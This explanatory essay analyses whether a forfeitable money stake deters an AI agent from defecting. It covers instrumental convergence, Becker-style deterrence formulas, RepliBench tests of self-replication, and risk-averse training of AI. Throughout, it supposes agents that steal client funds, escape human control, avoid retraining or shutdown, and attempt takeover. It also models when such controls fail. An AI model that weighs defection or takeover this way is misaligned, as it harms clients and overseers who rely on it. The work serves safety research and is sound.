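# How much a forfeitable stake matters to an AI agent with open-ended goals

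## Stakes, deterrence and goals that are not about money

A forfeitable stake, also called a bond or collateral, is money or another asset that an agent posts in advance and loses if it turns out to have broken an agreement. A defendant on bail, for example, leaves money with the court and gets it back only by appearing for trial. The same arrangement could be used with an AI agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and can hold and spend money. How strongly the stake would deter the agent from breaking an agreement depends on what the agent wants.

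Suppose an AI agent's only goal is to prove theorems. Before entrusting it with funds, a client asks it to post $40,000 of its own money, which it will forfeit if it takes the client's funds and the client finds out. A human bookkeeper would worry about paying rent or saving for retirement. The agent has neither concern, so why should it mind losing the $40,000?

An agent whose goal is to prove theorems should care about losing a $40,000 stake if it could otherwise use the money to prove more of them, for example by renting computing time or paying a mathematician to check its proofs. If it couldn't spend the money on anything that served its goal, it would lose nothing it cares about by forfeiting the stake, and the large sum held by the client would not deter it.

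### Why a theorem prover would want money

Economists describe what an agent wants with a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. When the agent is unsure what a choice will lead to, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results to get the expected utility of that choice. It then takes the choice with the highest expected utility. For the theorem prover, the simplest utility function is the number of theorems it proves.

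Theorems have terminal value for this agent, meaning that it values them for their own sake, while money has only instrumental value, as a means to something else. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates the difference with airline passengers, who all have tickets because they want to get somewhere, not because they enjoy buying tickets. The example also suggests that a passenger should mind losing a ticket only as much as the loss sets back the trip, which is hardly at all if the airline reprints it for free.

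The instrumental convergence thesis holds that almost any agent will want such means. *The Basic AI Drives*, by the computer scientist Omohundro (2008), opens with a chess-playing robot. He argued that, without special precautions, the robot would try to acquire resources with no regard for anyone's safety, because it was pursuing a goal and even though nobody had programmed it to do so. His central claim is that an agent can do better at nearly any goal if it has more matter, energy, space and time. Arbital uses this claim as a template for all others of this kind. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) explicitly added money to the argument. In that paper, the chess robot wants money for chess books and tutors, and more computing power to run its algorithms.

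The philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its name and its usual form. He argued that some instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal across a wide range of final (his word for terminal) goals and situations. Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. His list includes resource acquisition, self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement and better technology. One of his stock examples, an agent that cares only about calculating the decimals of pi, closely resembles the theorem prover.

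Bostrom claims that instrumental goals converge for a wide range of final goals and situations, not for all of them. Arbital states that a claim of convergence describes the default or the majority of cases, and that designers could deliberately build exceptions. Bostrom also allowed that an agent without the technology to turn generic resources into something useful may not find it worthwhile to gather them. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to examine whether the thesis is true. The thesis therefore supports a presumption that the theorem prover has some use for $40,000, but it doesn't establish how much.

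The goals at issue here are also open-ended, meaning that more resources can always serve them further. Theorem proving qualifies, since there is always another theorem to prove. A goal such as making 32 paperclips does not obviously qualify. Bostrom pointed out in a footnote that even an agent with that goal could go on acquiring resources without limit, to keep checking that there are 32 paperclips and that they meet the specification. But each further check adds much less than the one before, and his argument requires that the agent can acquire the extra resources without giving up anything it values. If the paperclip maker loses $40,000 after it has made and counted its 32 clips, it forgoes perhaps one more recount, whereas a theorem prover that loses the same sum forgoes theorems it could have proved. An open-ended goal therefore gives an agent a reason to avoid losing its stake at whatever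 stage it has reached.

An open-ended goal gives an agent a reason to protect its stake, but unfortunately also a reason to take other people's money. If $40,000 is worth keeping because it turns into theorems, the client's funds are worth taking for the same reason. Omohundro drew this conclusion alongside his example of the books and tutors, saying that the robot's harmless-looking goal would motivate it to break into computers and rob banks. Breaking the agreement that a stake secures is called defection, which can mean anything from pocketing a client's money to escaping human control altogether. Whether the agent has more reason to defect or to avoid forfeiture depends on the amounts involved.

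The philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposes comparing an AI system's best "rogue" option with its best option that is not rogue. He complains that discussions of AI risk tend to skip this step and infer that a system will seek power because it has some incentive to. The comparison covers the chance of success, what success would bring, what the system would have to do on the way, and how bad it would consider failure. One of his examples is an employee who considers hacking into her company's payment system. A forfeitable stake affects only the last of these factors, by making failure worse for the system. Carlsmith calls this kind of intervention option control (changing what an agent can choose between), as opposed to motivation control (changing what it wants). The theorem prover with $40,000 at risk therefore still pursues its goal as single-mindedly as before.

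### The standard condition

Economists worked out how large a stake must be to deter defection long before anyone considered AI agents. Let S be the stake, G what the agent gains by defecting, and q the chance that the client catches the defection and the agent forfeits the stake. Assume that an agent that keeps to the agreement gets its whole stake back, and that a defector who is caught loses both the stake and the gain. Assume also that the agent is risk-neutral, meaning it values each extra unit of resources equally.

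If the agent cooperates, it ends where it began, with a change of zero. If it defects, then with probability 1 − q it gets away with it and is up by G, and with probability q it is down by S. The expected change is

(1 − q)G − qS.

Defection is a losing bet when this is below zero, that is, when qS is greater than (1 − q)G. Dividing by q gives the condition:

S > G(1 − q)/q.

Suppose the agent could take $10,000 from the client and the chance of detection is one in five. Then G(1 − q)/q is $10,000 × 0.8/0.2, or $40,000, which is the client's figure. With that stake, a defecting agent expects to gain $8,000 (a four in five chance of $10,000) and to lose $8,000 (a one in five chance of losing $40,000), so the client should ask for a little more. This expected loss is the deterrent weight of the stake, the amount by which the threat of forfeiture lowers the agent's expected utility from defecting.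 It can be given in dollars here because the agent is risk-neutral and wants money, so its utility can be measured in dollars.

The reasoning goes back to the economist Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds the utility of using the same time and resources elsewhere. In his account, offenders face different costs and benefits from other people but need not have different basic motivations. The approach is unusually easy to apply to a machine because it requires no theory of the criminal mind.

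In Becker's formula, unlike the one above, the offender keeps the proceeds even when convicted and pays a fine out of them. A risk-neutral offender's expected gain is then G − qS, so the fine has to exceed G/q, which is $50,000 with the same numbers. The two answers always differ by exactly G, because taking back the loot is itself a penalty of that size. A client therefore needs the smaller stake if it can recover stolen funds, and the larger one if it cannot, perhaps because the agent has already spent them on computing time.

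| Chance of detection, q | Stake must exceed (gain recovered) | Stake must exceed (gain kept) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| 0.2 | $40,000 | $50,000 |
| 0.1 | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 0.01 | $990,000 | $1,000,000 |

G is $10,000 in every row. The answer is sensitive to q, which is also the number the client is least likely to know. If q is one in ten rather than one in five, the stake in the middle column more than doubles.

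A large penalty can make up for a small chance of detection. Becker saw that, for risk-neutral offenders, lowering the chance of conviction and raising the fine in proportion leaves deterrence unchanged and saves money on police and courts. *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) extends the idea from fines to bonds. One way it gives to keep law enforcers from accepting bribes is to pay them so well that the job is worth more than the bribe, and to recover the cost by charging an entrance fee. The fee is in effect a bond, which an enforcer loses along with the job.

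*Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989) models a risk-neutral worker who posts a bond and then either works or shirks. The firm can spend money on monitoring, but it has some chance of catching a shirker even if it spends none. A shirker who is caught forfeits the bond and the wage, then immediately finds another job at the going wage. The firm's best policy is to spend nothing on monitoring, pay the going wage, and demand a bond at least as large as Becker's G/q, which here is the benefit of shirking divided by the chance of detection without any spending on monitoring.

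Real firms do not do this. Dickens and colleagues reported that about 7 per cent of American private-sector workers outside agriculture were supervisors or inspectors in 1983, and that explicit up-front bonds were rare. The explanations they found most plausible were legal limits on penalty clauses in contracts and the damage that harsh punishments do to morale. They also considered the employer's temptation to accuse an honest worker and claim the bond, but doubted that this was what deterred the typical firm from using bonds. All of this concerns why employers do not ask for large bonds or why workers will not post them, so it is poor evidence about whether a posted bond deters misconduct. It is unknown whether AI agents have any counterpart to morale, but a client who stands to keep the $40,000 would face the same temptation to make a false accusation.

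### What the condition takes for granted

The condition S > G(1 − q)/q settles whether a stake deters the theorem prover only under four assumptions, all of which are easier to accept for a bookkeeper.

- Money is what the agent wants. This can be relaxed a little. If every $1,000 buys one theorem, the stake is worth 40 theorems and the gain 10, and the comparison comes out as before because the exchange rate cancels. It stops cancelling when defection brings something that money cannot buy. Suppose the agent could seize computing power that nobody would rent to it, worth 100 theorems. At the same one-in-five chance of detection the stake would then have to exceed 400 theorems, or $400,000.
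- Each dollar counts equally, whether it is the agent's last or its millionth. For an agent with a curved utility function the sum comes out differently.
- The stake is all that the agent loses. The worker in the model of Dickens and colleagues walks straight into another job. An agent caught stealing from one client may find that the others have heard about it, and in that case a smaller stake would do.
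- The money keeps its value to the agent after it defects. This is reasonable if the defection is a theft of $10,000. If the defection is an escape from human control, the agent may have no way to spend its $40,000 afterwards, or no need to.

From here on, we also assume that the agent itself bears the loss. The $40,000 belongs to the agent, which can no longer spend it on its goal once the client has it. This assumption can easily fail, as it does with bail. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Bounty Hunter's Pursuit of Justice* explains that many defendants pay a bondsman a non-refundable fee of around 10 per cent to put up his own money with the court. On a typical bond of $6,000, the defendant pays about $600 whether he appears or not, and the money that the court would keep is the bondsman's. Similarly, if a company posts the $40,000 on behalf of its agent, the company has a reason to watch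 the agent closely, but the stake gives the agent no reason to behave unless the company can pass the loss on to it.

The first question is whether money buys the agent anything it needs. The second is how losing the stake compares with everything else the agent could gain, which depends on its attitude to resources and on whether it has come to value money for its own sake. The next questions are how quickly it could earn the money back, what business and reputation it would lose along with the stake, and what it can expect to get back from locked funds if it cooperates. The final topics are defections that would leave the money worthless, the case for posting compute or access instead, and a numerical estimate that combines all of these.

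## Checking whether money buys what the agent needs

A client who asks the theorem prover for a $40,000 stake assumes that the agent could turn the money into theorems. Convertibility is how readily an agent can turn money into compute, influence or whatever else serves its goal. It depends on five conditions, each of which can fail.

- **The agent can hold funds.** An AI system is not a legal person, so a bank will not open an account in its name. If the company that runs the theorem prover empties its balance every month, the agent loses little by forfeiting $40,000 that it was about to lose anyway.
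- **Sellers will deal with it.** A cloud provider that asks every customer for a passport or a company registration will turn the agent away, whatever its balance.
- **What it needs is for sale.** Suppose the agent is stuck because its operator won't let it run a proof checker. More computing time does nothing about that.
- **It can spend the money in time.** If the client returns the stake after 90 days and the operator replaces the agent after 30, the agent never gets to use it, unless a successor with the same goal inherits the money.
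- **Nobody will seize the purchase.** An operator that discovers a server the agent has rented can simply shut it down.

A stake can remain as effective when money is hard to convert into what the agent needs. If obstacles double the price of a theorem from $1,000 to $2,000, the stake and the money the agent could steal both lose half their value to the agent, so their relative value stays the same.

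The obstacles weaken the stake when defection would bring the agent something other than money. For instance, the stake needed to deter the agent from seizing computing power worth 100 theorems doubles from $400,000 to $800,000. The obstacles can also affect the stake and stolen money differently. If the client holds the stake for a year but the agent can spend stolen money today, the stake deters less.

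### How agents pay, and what they can obtain

AI agents that buy things today usually spend somebody else's money. A person or company gives the agent a card number or account access, often with a spending limit, but still owns the balance, so the agent has nothing of its own to forfeit. A cryptocurrency wallet comes closer to ownership, because whoever holds the private key can spend from it, and a program can hold a key.

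A program with a wallet can pay for web services through x402, a payment protocol that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in 2025. When the agent's software requests a service, the server replies with 402, the web's reserved response code for "Payment Required", along with a price and the currencies it accepts. The software then signs a payment, typically in a stablecoin (a token whose issuer aims to keep it worth one dollar), and repeats the request. The server verifies the payment and delivers the service.

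The agent doesn't need to open an account for any of this, so x402 helps with the first two conditions wherever sellers accept it. It doesn't widen the range of things on sale or make the money safe. An operator may keep its own copy of the key, and the issuers of the main dollar stablecoins can freeze the tokens at an address.

RepliBench (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, tests whether agents can obtain resources for themselves. Its 20 families of tasks cover getting money and compute, copying out a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and installing and maintaining a copy elsewhere. The five models tested could rent servers from cloud providers but struggled with identity checks. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families. On the hardest version of each family, that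 fell to 9 of 20.

These results describe models from early 2025, and the agents of late 2026 may be more capable. A stake matters more to an agent that can get through identity checks, because it has more uses for its money, and less to an agent that can get compute without paying for it, because it needs less money.

### Compute

The theorem prover would most obviously buy time on GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems. Specialist cloud providers rented out Nvidia's H100, a widely used GPU, for roughly $2 to $3 an hour during 2025. At $2.50 an hour, $100,000 buys 40,000 GPU-hours, enough to run an eight-GPU server for almost seven months. Prices vary by chip, contract and month, so an assessor should divide the stake by a price quoted on the day of the assessment.

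| Rent per GPU-hour | GPU-hours for $100,000 | GPU-hours for $40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| $2.50 | 40,000 | 16,000 |
| $5.00 | 20,000 | 8,000 |
| $10.00 | 10,000 | 4,000 |

How useful 16,000 GPU-hours are to the theorem prover depends on what it can run on them. It could run freely available proof-search software, but it could not run a copy of itself on rented chips without the model's weights. If its developer sells access to the model, it could also buy calls to a copy like any other customer.

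Some plans also have a minimum size. If the agent wants to train a better prover and this takes a million GPU-hours, it would cost $2.5 million at $2.50 an hour. A $40,000 stake hardly helps with that unless the agent can raise the rest. But if the agent already has the other $2.46 million, losing the stake would stop the whole plan.

### Influence

An agent can turn money into influence most directly by hiring people. At an assumed $40 an hour, $100,000 pays for 2,500 hours, or a little over a year of one person's full-time work. The theorem prover could hire a mathematician to check its proofs. An agent with political aims could pay for research, advertising or a lobbyist.

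It is harder to tell how much persuasion money can buy. A language model can already produce arguments for very little money, so it would mainly be paying for an audience. An audience is useful if the agent wants to change what a large number of people think, but much less useful if the outcome depends on three managers at the company that runs it. They may already read everything it writes, and they would be alarmed to find it paying somebody to lobby them. Officials and employees are also generally forbidden to sell their decisions. An agent may therefore be able to buy a good deal of influence in general but almost none over the people who control it.

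### What markets rarely sell

Some of the things an AI agent might want most are not for sale. A developer that keeps its model's weights secret will not sell them to the model for $100,000, because they cost far more than that to produce and the developer would give up control of the system by selling them.

Permissions are similar. The operator decides which tools the agent can call and whether it has memory or can contact other agents. Operators can also withdraw all of these, and Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, list such withdrawals among the sanctions available against agents that collude. An operator that restricts an agent because it distrusts it is unlikely to lift the restriction for a fee. (An operator could, however, ask the agent to stake compute or access instead of currency.)

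An agent might also want freedom from retraining, because retraining could change its goals. Researchers disagree about how much it would want this. Gallow finds that, in simple cases, an agent with randomly chosen desires is more likely than not to prefer keeping them. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals at all. An agent that does want this freedom can't buy it from a developer that refuses to sell, but it might get it by escaping. A cash stake is weakest in this case, because money can't replace what the agent would gain.

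### Whether instrumental convergence settles the matter

The instrumental convergence thesis holds that resources help with nearly every goal. If so, they probably help with this agent's goal too, and checking might seem unnecessary. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt to prove something like this thesis.

They model an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A reward function, which assigns a reward to every state, represents its goal. The power of a state s is, roughly, how well the agent could do from there on average, across many possible reward functions:

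Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here γ is the discount factor, which shrinks a reward for each step of delay. V\* is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over reward functions. An agent with more options has more power. For example, if each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that has been shut down is stuck in one state, whose power is 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

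Turner and colleagues define what "most" goals favour by taking a reward function and shuffling which states get which rewards. If two actions lead to separate parts of the environment, and the options after the first include a copy of the options after the second, then at least as many of the shuffled reward functions favour the first action as favour the second. Shutdown is usually a single state with no exit, so for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, most shuffles make it best to avoid shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, avoiding an immediate death is best under most reward functions, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's real scoring.

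Money appears in the paper only as an illustration of power. Turner and colleagues extrapolate from their theorems to conjecture that agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they have not proved it.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that the theorems show much less than people have taken from them. He first objects that a result about avoiding shutdown doesn't show that agents would seize resources, let alone enough to disempower humanity. He then imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in forever but never leave. By the same counting argument, most agents would enter it. If they would, developers have an easy way to make them safe. But if they wouldn't, because the states in Dreamland are all much alike, then counting options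 is a poor way to predict what agents do.

Money can also add options that don't help the agent. A gift card for a shop with a million products adds a million options, but it is worthless to the theorem prover if the shop sells only shoes.

Thorstad's last objection matters most for a stake. How an agent would behave if its values were shuffled tells us little about how it will behave with the values it has. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and the many other crimes he could commit against her don't make him more likely to commit one. An assessor also deals with one particular agent, and usually knows something about its goal.

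An older model, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, deals with resources directly. As Thorstad (2024) describes it in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, an agent divides its resources among regions of the universe, and using resources in a region can yield more. The agent prefers to take all the resources out of one region whenever they would serve it better in another. But the model's rules specify what resources can do in each region, so convertibility is an assumption of the model, and the assessor is trying to find out whether it holds.

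#### Having money and going after it

Gallow distinguishes the claim that resources would be valuable for an agent to have from the claim that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. Bostrom's version of the thesis doesn't separate the two. Gallow says being a billionaire might well help him achieve his ends, but he isn't trying to become one because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. Similarly, Thorstad says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

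Both examples concern people who would have to go out and get the money, whereas an agent that has posted a stake already has it. Gallow would presumably object if he had a billion dollars and someone took it away. A stake has some deterrent effect if the money is valuable to have, which is a weaker and more plausible claim than that the money is worth going out to get.

Even the weaker claim is uncertain if we know nothing about the agent. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires and shows that, for any two actions in a one-off decision, its desires are as likely to favour one as the other. He does find that the agent is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, or give it more choices later, but he finds no general bias towards acquiring resources. For example, an agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk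 as soon as possible would waste time by stopping to gather resources.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) replies to both critics by defending a limited version of the thesis. He measures an agent's power by the range of prospects it can bring about, where a prospect gives each final outcome a probability. If an agent can do everything with the money that it could do without it, having the money can't leave it worse off. If the money also lets it improve on every prospect it had before, whatever it wants, then any agent that maximises expected utility and isn't indifferent between all outcomes will strictly prefer to have the money, and will take a small enough risk to get it. He gives money, energy and compute as examples of resources that might do this, but admits that treating them this way involves "quite a bit of idealization".

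The first of these results implies that the weight of a stake is at least zero, since an agent can always leave money unspent. The second implies that the weight is above zero, but only if the money helps with whatever the agent wants, which amounts to assuming that the money is convertible. Neither result establishes how far above zero the weight is.

Gallow and Tarsney seem to disagree mainly because they describe outcomes differently. Gallow's agent can care about which action it took as well as the result, so it could prefer proving a theorem after keeping the money to proving the same theorem after losing it, or the reverse. Tarsney's agent cares only about final outcomes, which it might reach by either route. Tarsney's model fits the theorem prover better, because the prover counts theorems and doesn't care how it got them, but Gallow's model is the better warning about an agent whose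 goal is unknown.

Tarsney also responds to the bank example, suggesting that if we know nothing about an agent, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so the two roughly cancel. But we rarely know nothing about an agent, because developers train it and clients can watch it work. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne take the middle position that AI systems may want power, but not strongly enough to destroy everyone else for it, much as a state can seek power without destroying its rivals.

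#### This sum and this agent

Even if the thesis is true, it concerns resources in general and most possible goals. A stake is a particular sum of one kind of money, posted by one agent, so the thesis does not show that $40,000 is useful to the theorem prover.

How useful a sum of money is to an agent depends on the agent's preferences, even when it can clearly spend the money. Tarsney contrasts an agent that finds most outcomes nearly ideal and mainly wants protection from a few disasters with one that finds most outcomes nearly worthless and mainly wants better odds of a rare success. Suppose one theorem prover worries about losing its library of proofs, while another cares only about settling a single famous conjecture. The first could buy very good backups with $40,000, but the same sum might not noticeably improve the second's chances of settling the conjecture.

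An assessor also needs to know what would count as helping. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it is to promote a goal. This is easy for the theorem prover, because we can count the extra theorems it expects to prove. It's hard to say what $40,000 would add for an agent that wants to make people wiser, so an assessor should be just as unsure how much the stake matters to it.

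### Questions for an assessor

An assessor can ask the agent the questions below, but should check its answers against other sources. An agent that intends to defect has a reason to exaggerate what money does for it, because it wants the client to accept a small stake. Records of what the agent has bought, and of whether it got more done afterwards, are better evidence.

The assessor can use the answers to roughly discount the stake. Suppose the assessor estimates a 60 per cent chance that the operator will leave the money alone and, if it does, a 50 per cent chance that the sellers the agent needs will serve it. A $40,000 stake should then count as $12,000 (0.6 × 0.5 × $40,000) when weighed against a non-monetary gain. If any condition has certainly failed, the stake should count as zero.

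| Question | Answer that should lower the stake's weight |
|---|---|
| Who controls the account or the private key? | The operator, which can take the balance at any time |
| What has the agent bought so far, and what difference did it make? | Nothing, or purchases that made no difference |
| What is holding it back at the moment? | A permission or someone's approval, not a shortage of compute or labour |
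| Does it already get compute or labour free? | Yes, as much as it can use |
| Will the sellers it needs accept it as a customer? | Only with identity documents or the operator's consent |
| What is the smallest purchase that would help? | One that costs far more than the stake and any other money it could raise |
| When could it spend the money? | After its operator plans to replace it |
| Who could take the purchase away? | The operator, which could find and shut down a rented server |
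| What would it gain by defecting? | Something it can't buy, such as its own weights or freedom from retraining |

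## Comparing the stake with everything else the agent could gain

The standard condition compares the stake with the gain from an ordinary theft. An agent with open-ended goals might also have a small chance of gaining far more, for example by escaping human control and taking over much of the economy. Suppose the theorem prover has $1 million and posts half of it as a stake. A successful takeover would give it resources worth $100 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year. If the attempt fails, it forfeits the stake and keeps the other $500,000.

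Whether the stake deters the agent depends partly on its chance of success, but mostly on how quickly extra money loses value to it. If the agent values every dollar equally, a $500,000 stake deters it only when its chance of success is below one in 200 million. If it values each extra dollar less than the one before, the same stake can deter it when that chance is 3 per cent, or even 30 per cent.

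### A condition that fits any agent

Let p be the chance that the takeover succeeds, V the agent's total resources if it does, and W its wealth apart from the stake S. An agent that cooperates ends up with W + S if it gets its stake back and can use it, which has probability r, and with W otherwise. An agent that attempts a takeover ends up with V or W. Write u(w) for the utility of having resources w. Cooperating has the higher expected utility when

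r × u(W + S) + (1 − r) × u(W) > p × u(V) + (1 − p) × u(W).

Subtracting u(W) from both sides and rearranging gives

p < r × [u(W + S) − u(W)] / [u(V) − u(W)].

The fraction compares getting the stake back with winning the prize, each measured as an improvement on having only W. For the moment we take r to be 1, so the agent is sure to get the stake back. If getting it back is a tenth as large an improvement as winning, the stake deters any takeover with less than a 10 per cent chance of success.

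### Linear, logarithmic and CARA utility

For a risk-neutral agent, whose utility is linear (u(w) = w), the condition becomes S > p(V − W). If the takeover has a one-in-a-million chance of success, the stake must exceed about $100 million, 200 times what the theorem prover has posted. A prize ten times as large would require ten times the stake.

Under logarithmic utility, u(w) = ln w, every doubling of wealth is equally good. Getting the stake back doubles the theorem prover's wealth once, from $500,000 to $1 million, while winning would double it about 27.6 times. The stake therefore adds about 1/27.6 as much utility as the prize, and it deters the agent while p is below about 3.6 per cent. The size of the prize matters much less here, since making V ten times larger would add only 3.3 doublings and lower the limit to 3.2 per cent.

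The third case is CARA, or constant absolute risk aversion, with u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw). This utility climbs towards 1 without ever reaching it, and the number α sets how soon it levels off. With α = 0.000001, the first $1 million takes the agent 63 per cent of the way. Suppose the prize is unlimited, so that u(V) is 1. Then

u(V) − u(W) = e^(−αW), and

u(W + S) − u(W) = e^(−αW) × (1 − e^(−αS)).

Dividing one by the other cancels e^(−αW), and the condition becomes

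p < r(1 − e^(−αS)).

For a $500,000 stake and r = 1, the limit is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39 per cent. The agent's other wealth no longer appears in the condition, so the limit is the same however rich the agent is.

| Utility over resources | The stake deters while p is below | Limit for a $500,000 stake | Stake needed if p is one in a million | Stake needed if p is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | S/(V − W) | 1 in 200 million | $100 million | $10 trillion |
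| Logarithmic | ln((W + S)/W) / ln(V/W) | 3.6% | $9.56 | $2.9 million |
| CARA, α = 0.000001 | 1 − e^(−αS) | 39% | $1 | $105,000 |

W is $500,000 and r is 1 in every row, and V is $100 trillion except under CARA, where it is unlimited.

The two risk-averse agents would give up a one-in-a-million chance of a takeover to protect less than $10, while the risk-neutral agent would do so only with $100 million at risk. A client who doesn't know the agent's attitude to risk could ask for a stake that is millions of times too large or too small.

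### Why r limits every stake

So far we have assumed that the agent is certain to get its stake back. If it isn't, the limit on p falls in proportion to r. As long as the stake is no bigger than the prize, the fraction in the general condition can't exceed 1, so the limit can't exceed r, whatever the agent's attitude to risk.

Suppose the theorem prover thinks it has only a 30 per cent chance of getting its money back and being able to use it. With the CARA utility above, a $500,000 stake then deters takeovers with up to a 12 per cent chance of success, and a $5 million stake deters those with up to a 29.8 per cent chance. Raising the stake to $5 billion adds almost no deterrence. A takeover with a 35 per cent chance of success is still more likely to succeed than the agent is to recover and use its stake, and the agent would gain more from it. The client would do better to make the return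 of the stake more certain, though it can't control every cause of a low r, such as an agent's belief that money will soon be useless.

### How other wealth changes deterrence

An agent that does well in business may earn so much that its stake becomes a small share of its wealth. The table shows how the limit on p changes as the theorem prover's other wealth grows while its stake stays at $500,000.

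| Other wealth, W | Linear | Logarithmic | CARA, α = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 1 in 200 million | 11% | 39% |
| $500,000 | 1 in 200 million | 3.6% | 39% |
| $5 million | 1 in 200 million | 0.57% | 39% |
| $50 million | 1 in 200 million | 0.07% | 39% |

If agents have logarithmic utility, $500,000 matters much more to one with $50,000 than to one with $50 million, to whom it is negligible. A client dealing with such an agent would have to raise the stake roughly in proportion to the agent's wealth, and so would need to know how much the agent owns.

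All this assumes that the agent keeps its other wealth after a failed takeover. If the operator would seize that wealth too, it works as a second stake. The CARA limit rises from 39 to 63 per cent when the agent stands to lose the whole $1 million. With logarithmic utility, the limit rises from 3.6 to 27 per cent if a failed takeover leaves the agent with $1,000. A client can therefore gain more from being able to seize an agent's other accounts than from a larger stake.

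### Training agents to be risk-averse

Since an agent's attitude to resources matters so much, developers might try to choose it. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, recommends that AI companies train their systems to be risk-averse in resources. The companies would still aim to give the systems good goals, but a system that ended up with bad ones might at least prefer a modest, reliable payment to a risky rebellion. A footnote in the paper's forum version traces the idea to Shulman's work in 2010 and Bostrom's in 2014 on "resource-satiable preferences".

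Thornley and MacAskill have in mind payments that humans make to an AI, whereas a stake is money that the agent already owns. The calculation is the same because all that matters is how much better off the agent is after cooperating than after a failed rebellion. Their main example is a CARA agent with α = 0.01, which is extremely risk-averse. It has a 50 per cent chance of winning an unlimited prize by rebelling, and ends up with nothing if it fails. If it cooperates, it expects the humans to keep their promise to pay with a probability of only 51 per cent. Solving the CARA condition for the size of the payment gives

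S > (1/α) × ln(r/(r − p)).

With these numbers the payment must exceed 100 × ln 51, or $393.18, which they put at about $394. If the agent discounts future money at 10 per cent a year, a wage of about 10 cents a day has the same value. A risk-neutral agent in the same position would want almost the entire universe, since a 51 per cent chance of payment has to match a 50 per cent chance of everything. (When payment is certain, it would want just over half.)

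The sum is as high as $394 only because r and p are so close. If the agent were 90 per cent sure of payment, $82 would be enough, but if it thought payment no more likely than a successful rebellion, no sum would be enough.

An agent can be much less risk-averse than this and still be affordable to pay. With α = 0.000001, the value in the tables above, Thornley and MacAskill put the necessary payment at about $3.94 million, or a wage of around $1,000 a day. This agent is almost risk-neutral in small gambles, and is roughly indifferent between a sure $1,000 and an even chance of $2,001. The theorem prover's $500,000 stake would not stop it from taking a 50 per cent chance of success. At r = 0.51, the stake deters it only when the chance of success is at most about 20 per cent.

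#### Why CARA

Thornley and MacAskill prefer CARA to other forms of risk aversion partly because its utility has an upper bound. Without a bound, some prize is always large enough to tempt the agent, however small the chance of winning it. Logarithmic utility has no bound, but the prize may have to be enormous. If W and S are both $500,000 and p is 1 per cent, V has to exceed $500,000 × 2^100, or about 6 × 10^35 dollars. That is far more than everything on Earth is worth, though an agent that hopes to control the universe might be considering a prize that large.

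Utility functions other than CARA can also be bounded. One is u(w) = −1/w, for which the limit on p with an unlimited prize is r × S/(W + S). This is 50 per cent when the agent has $500,000 besides its $500,000 stake, but only 1 per cent when it has $50 million besides the stake. But CARA is the only kind of risk aversion under which an agent's choices between gambles don't depend on how rich it is. An agent with CARA therefore doesn't take bigger risks as it gets richer, and trainers can reward the right choices without knowing how much the agent thinks it owns.

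#### Why more risk aversion isn't always better

Risk aversion can make takeovers unattractive, but too much of it can make small thefts attractive, because an extremely risk-averse agent cares mostly about the chance of getting something and hardly at all about how much. Thornley and MacAskill consider an agent that can either cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success. At α = 0.01, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.50 and stealing 0.09, so the agent cooperates. When the agent is more risk-averse, at α = 0.1, the figures are 0.51 and 0.63, so it steals.

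The theorem prover could make the same choice with its client's money. Suppose it believes the client has a 30 per cent chance of keeping the stake even if the prover behaves, and that it has a 20 per cent chance of being caught if it steals. It would then get nothing from the deal 30 per cent of the time if it were honest, but only 20 per cent of the time if it stole. A sufficiently risk-averse agent would steal, and a more trustworthy client would change its decision but a larger stake wouldn't.

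### Objections to the proposal

An agent that prefers a 51 per cent chance of $394 to a 50 per cent chance of the universe looks foolish, and a clever agent might reason its way out of that preference. Thornley and MacAskill reply that the preference has none of the usual defects that would push an agent to change it. CARA agents maximise expected utility, so nobody can get them to accept, one by one, trades that together are certain to leave them poorer.

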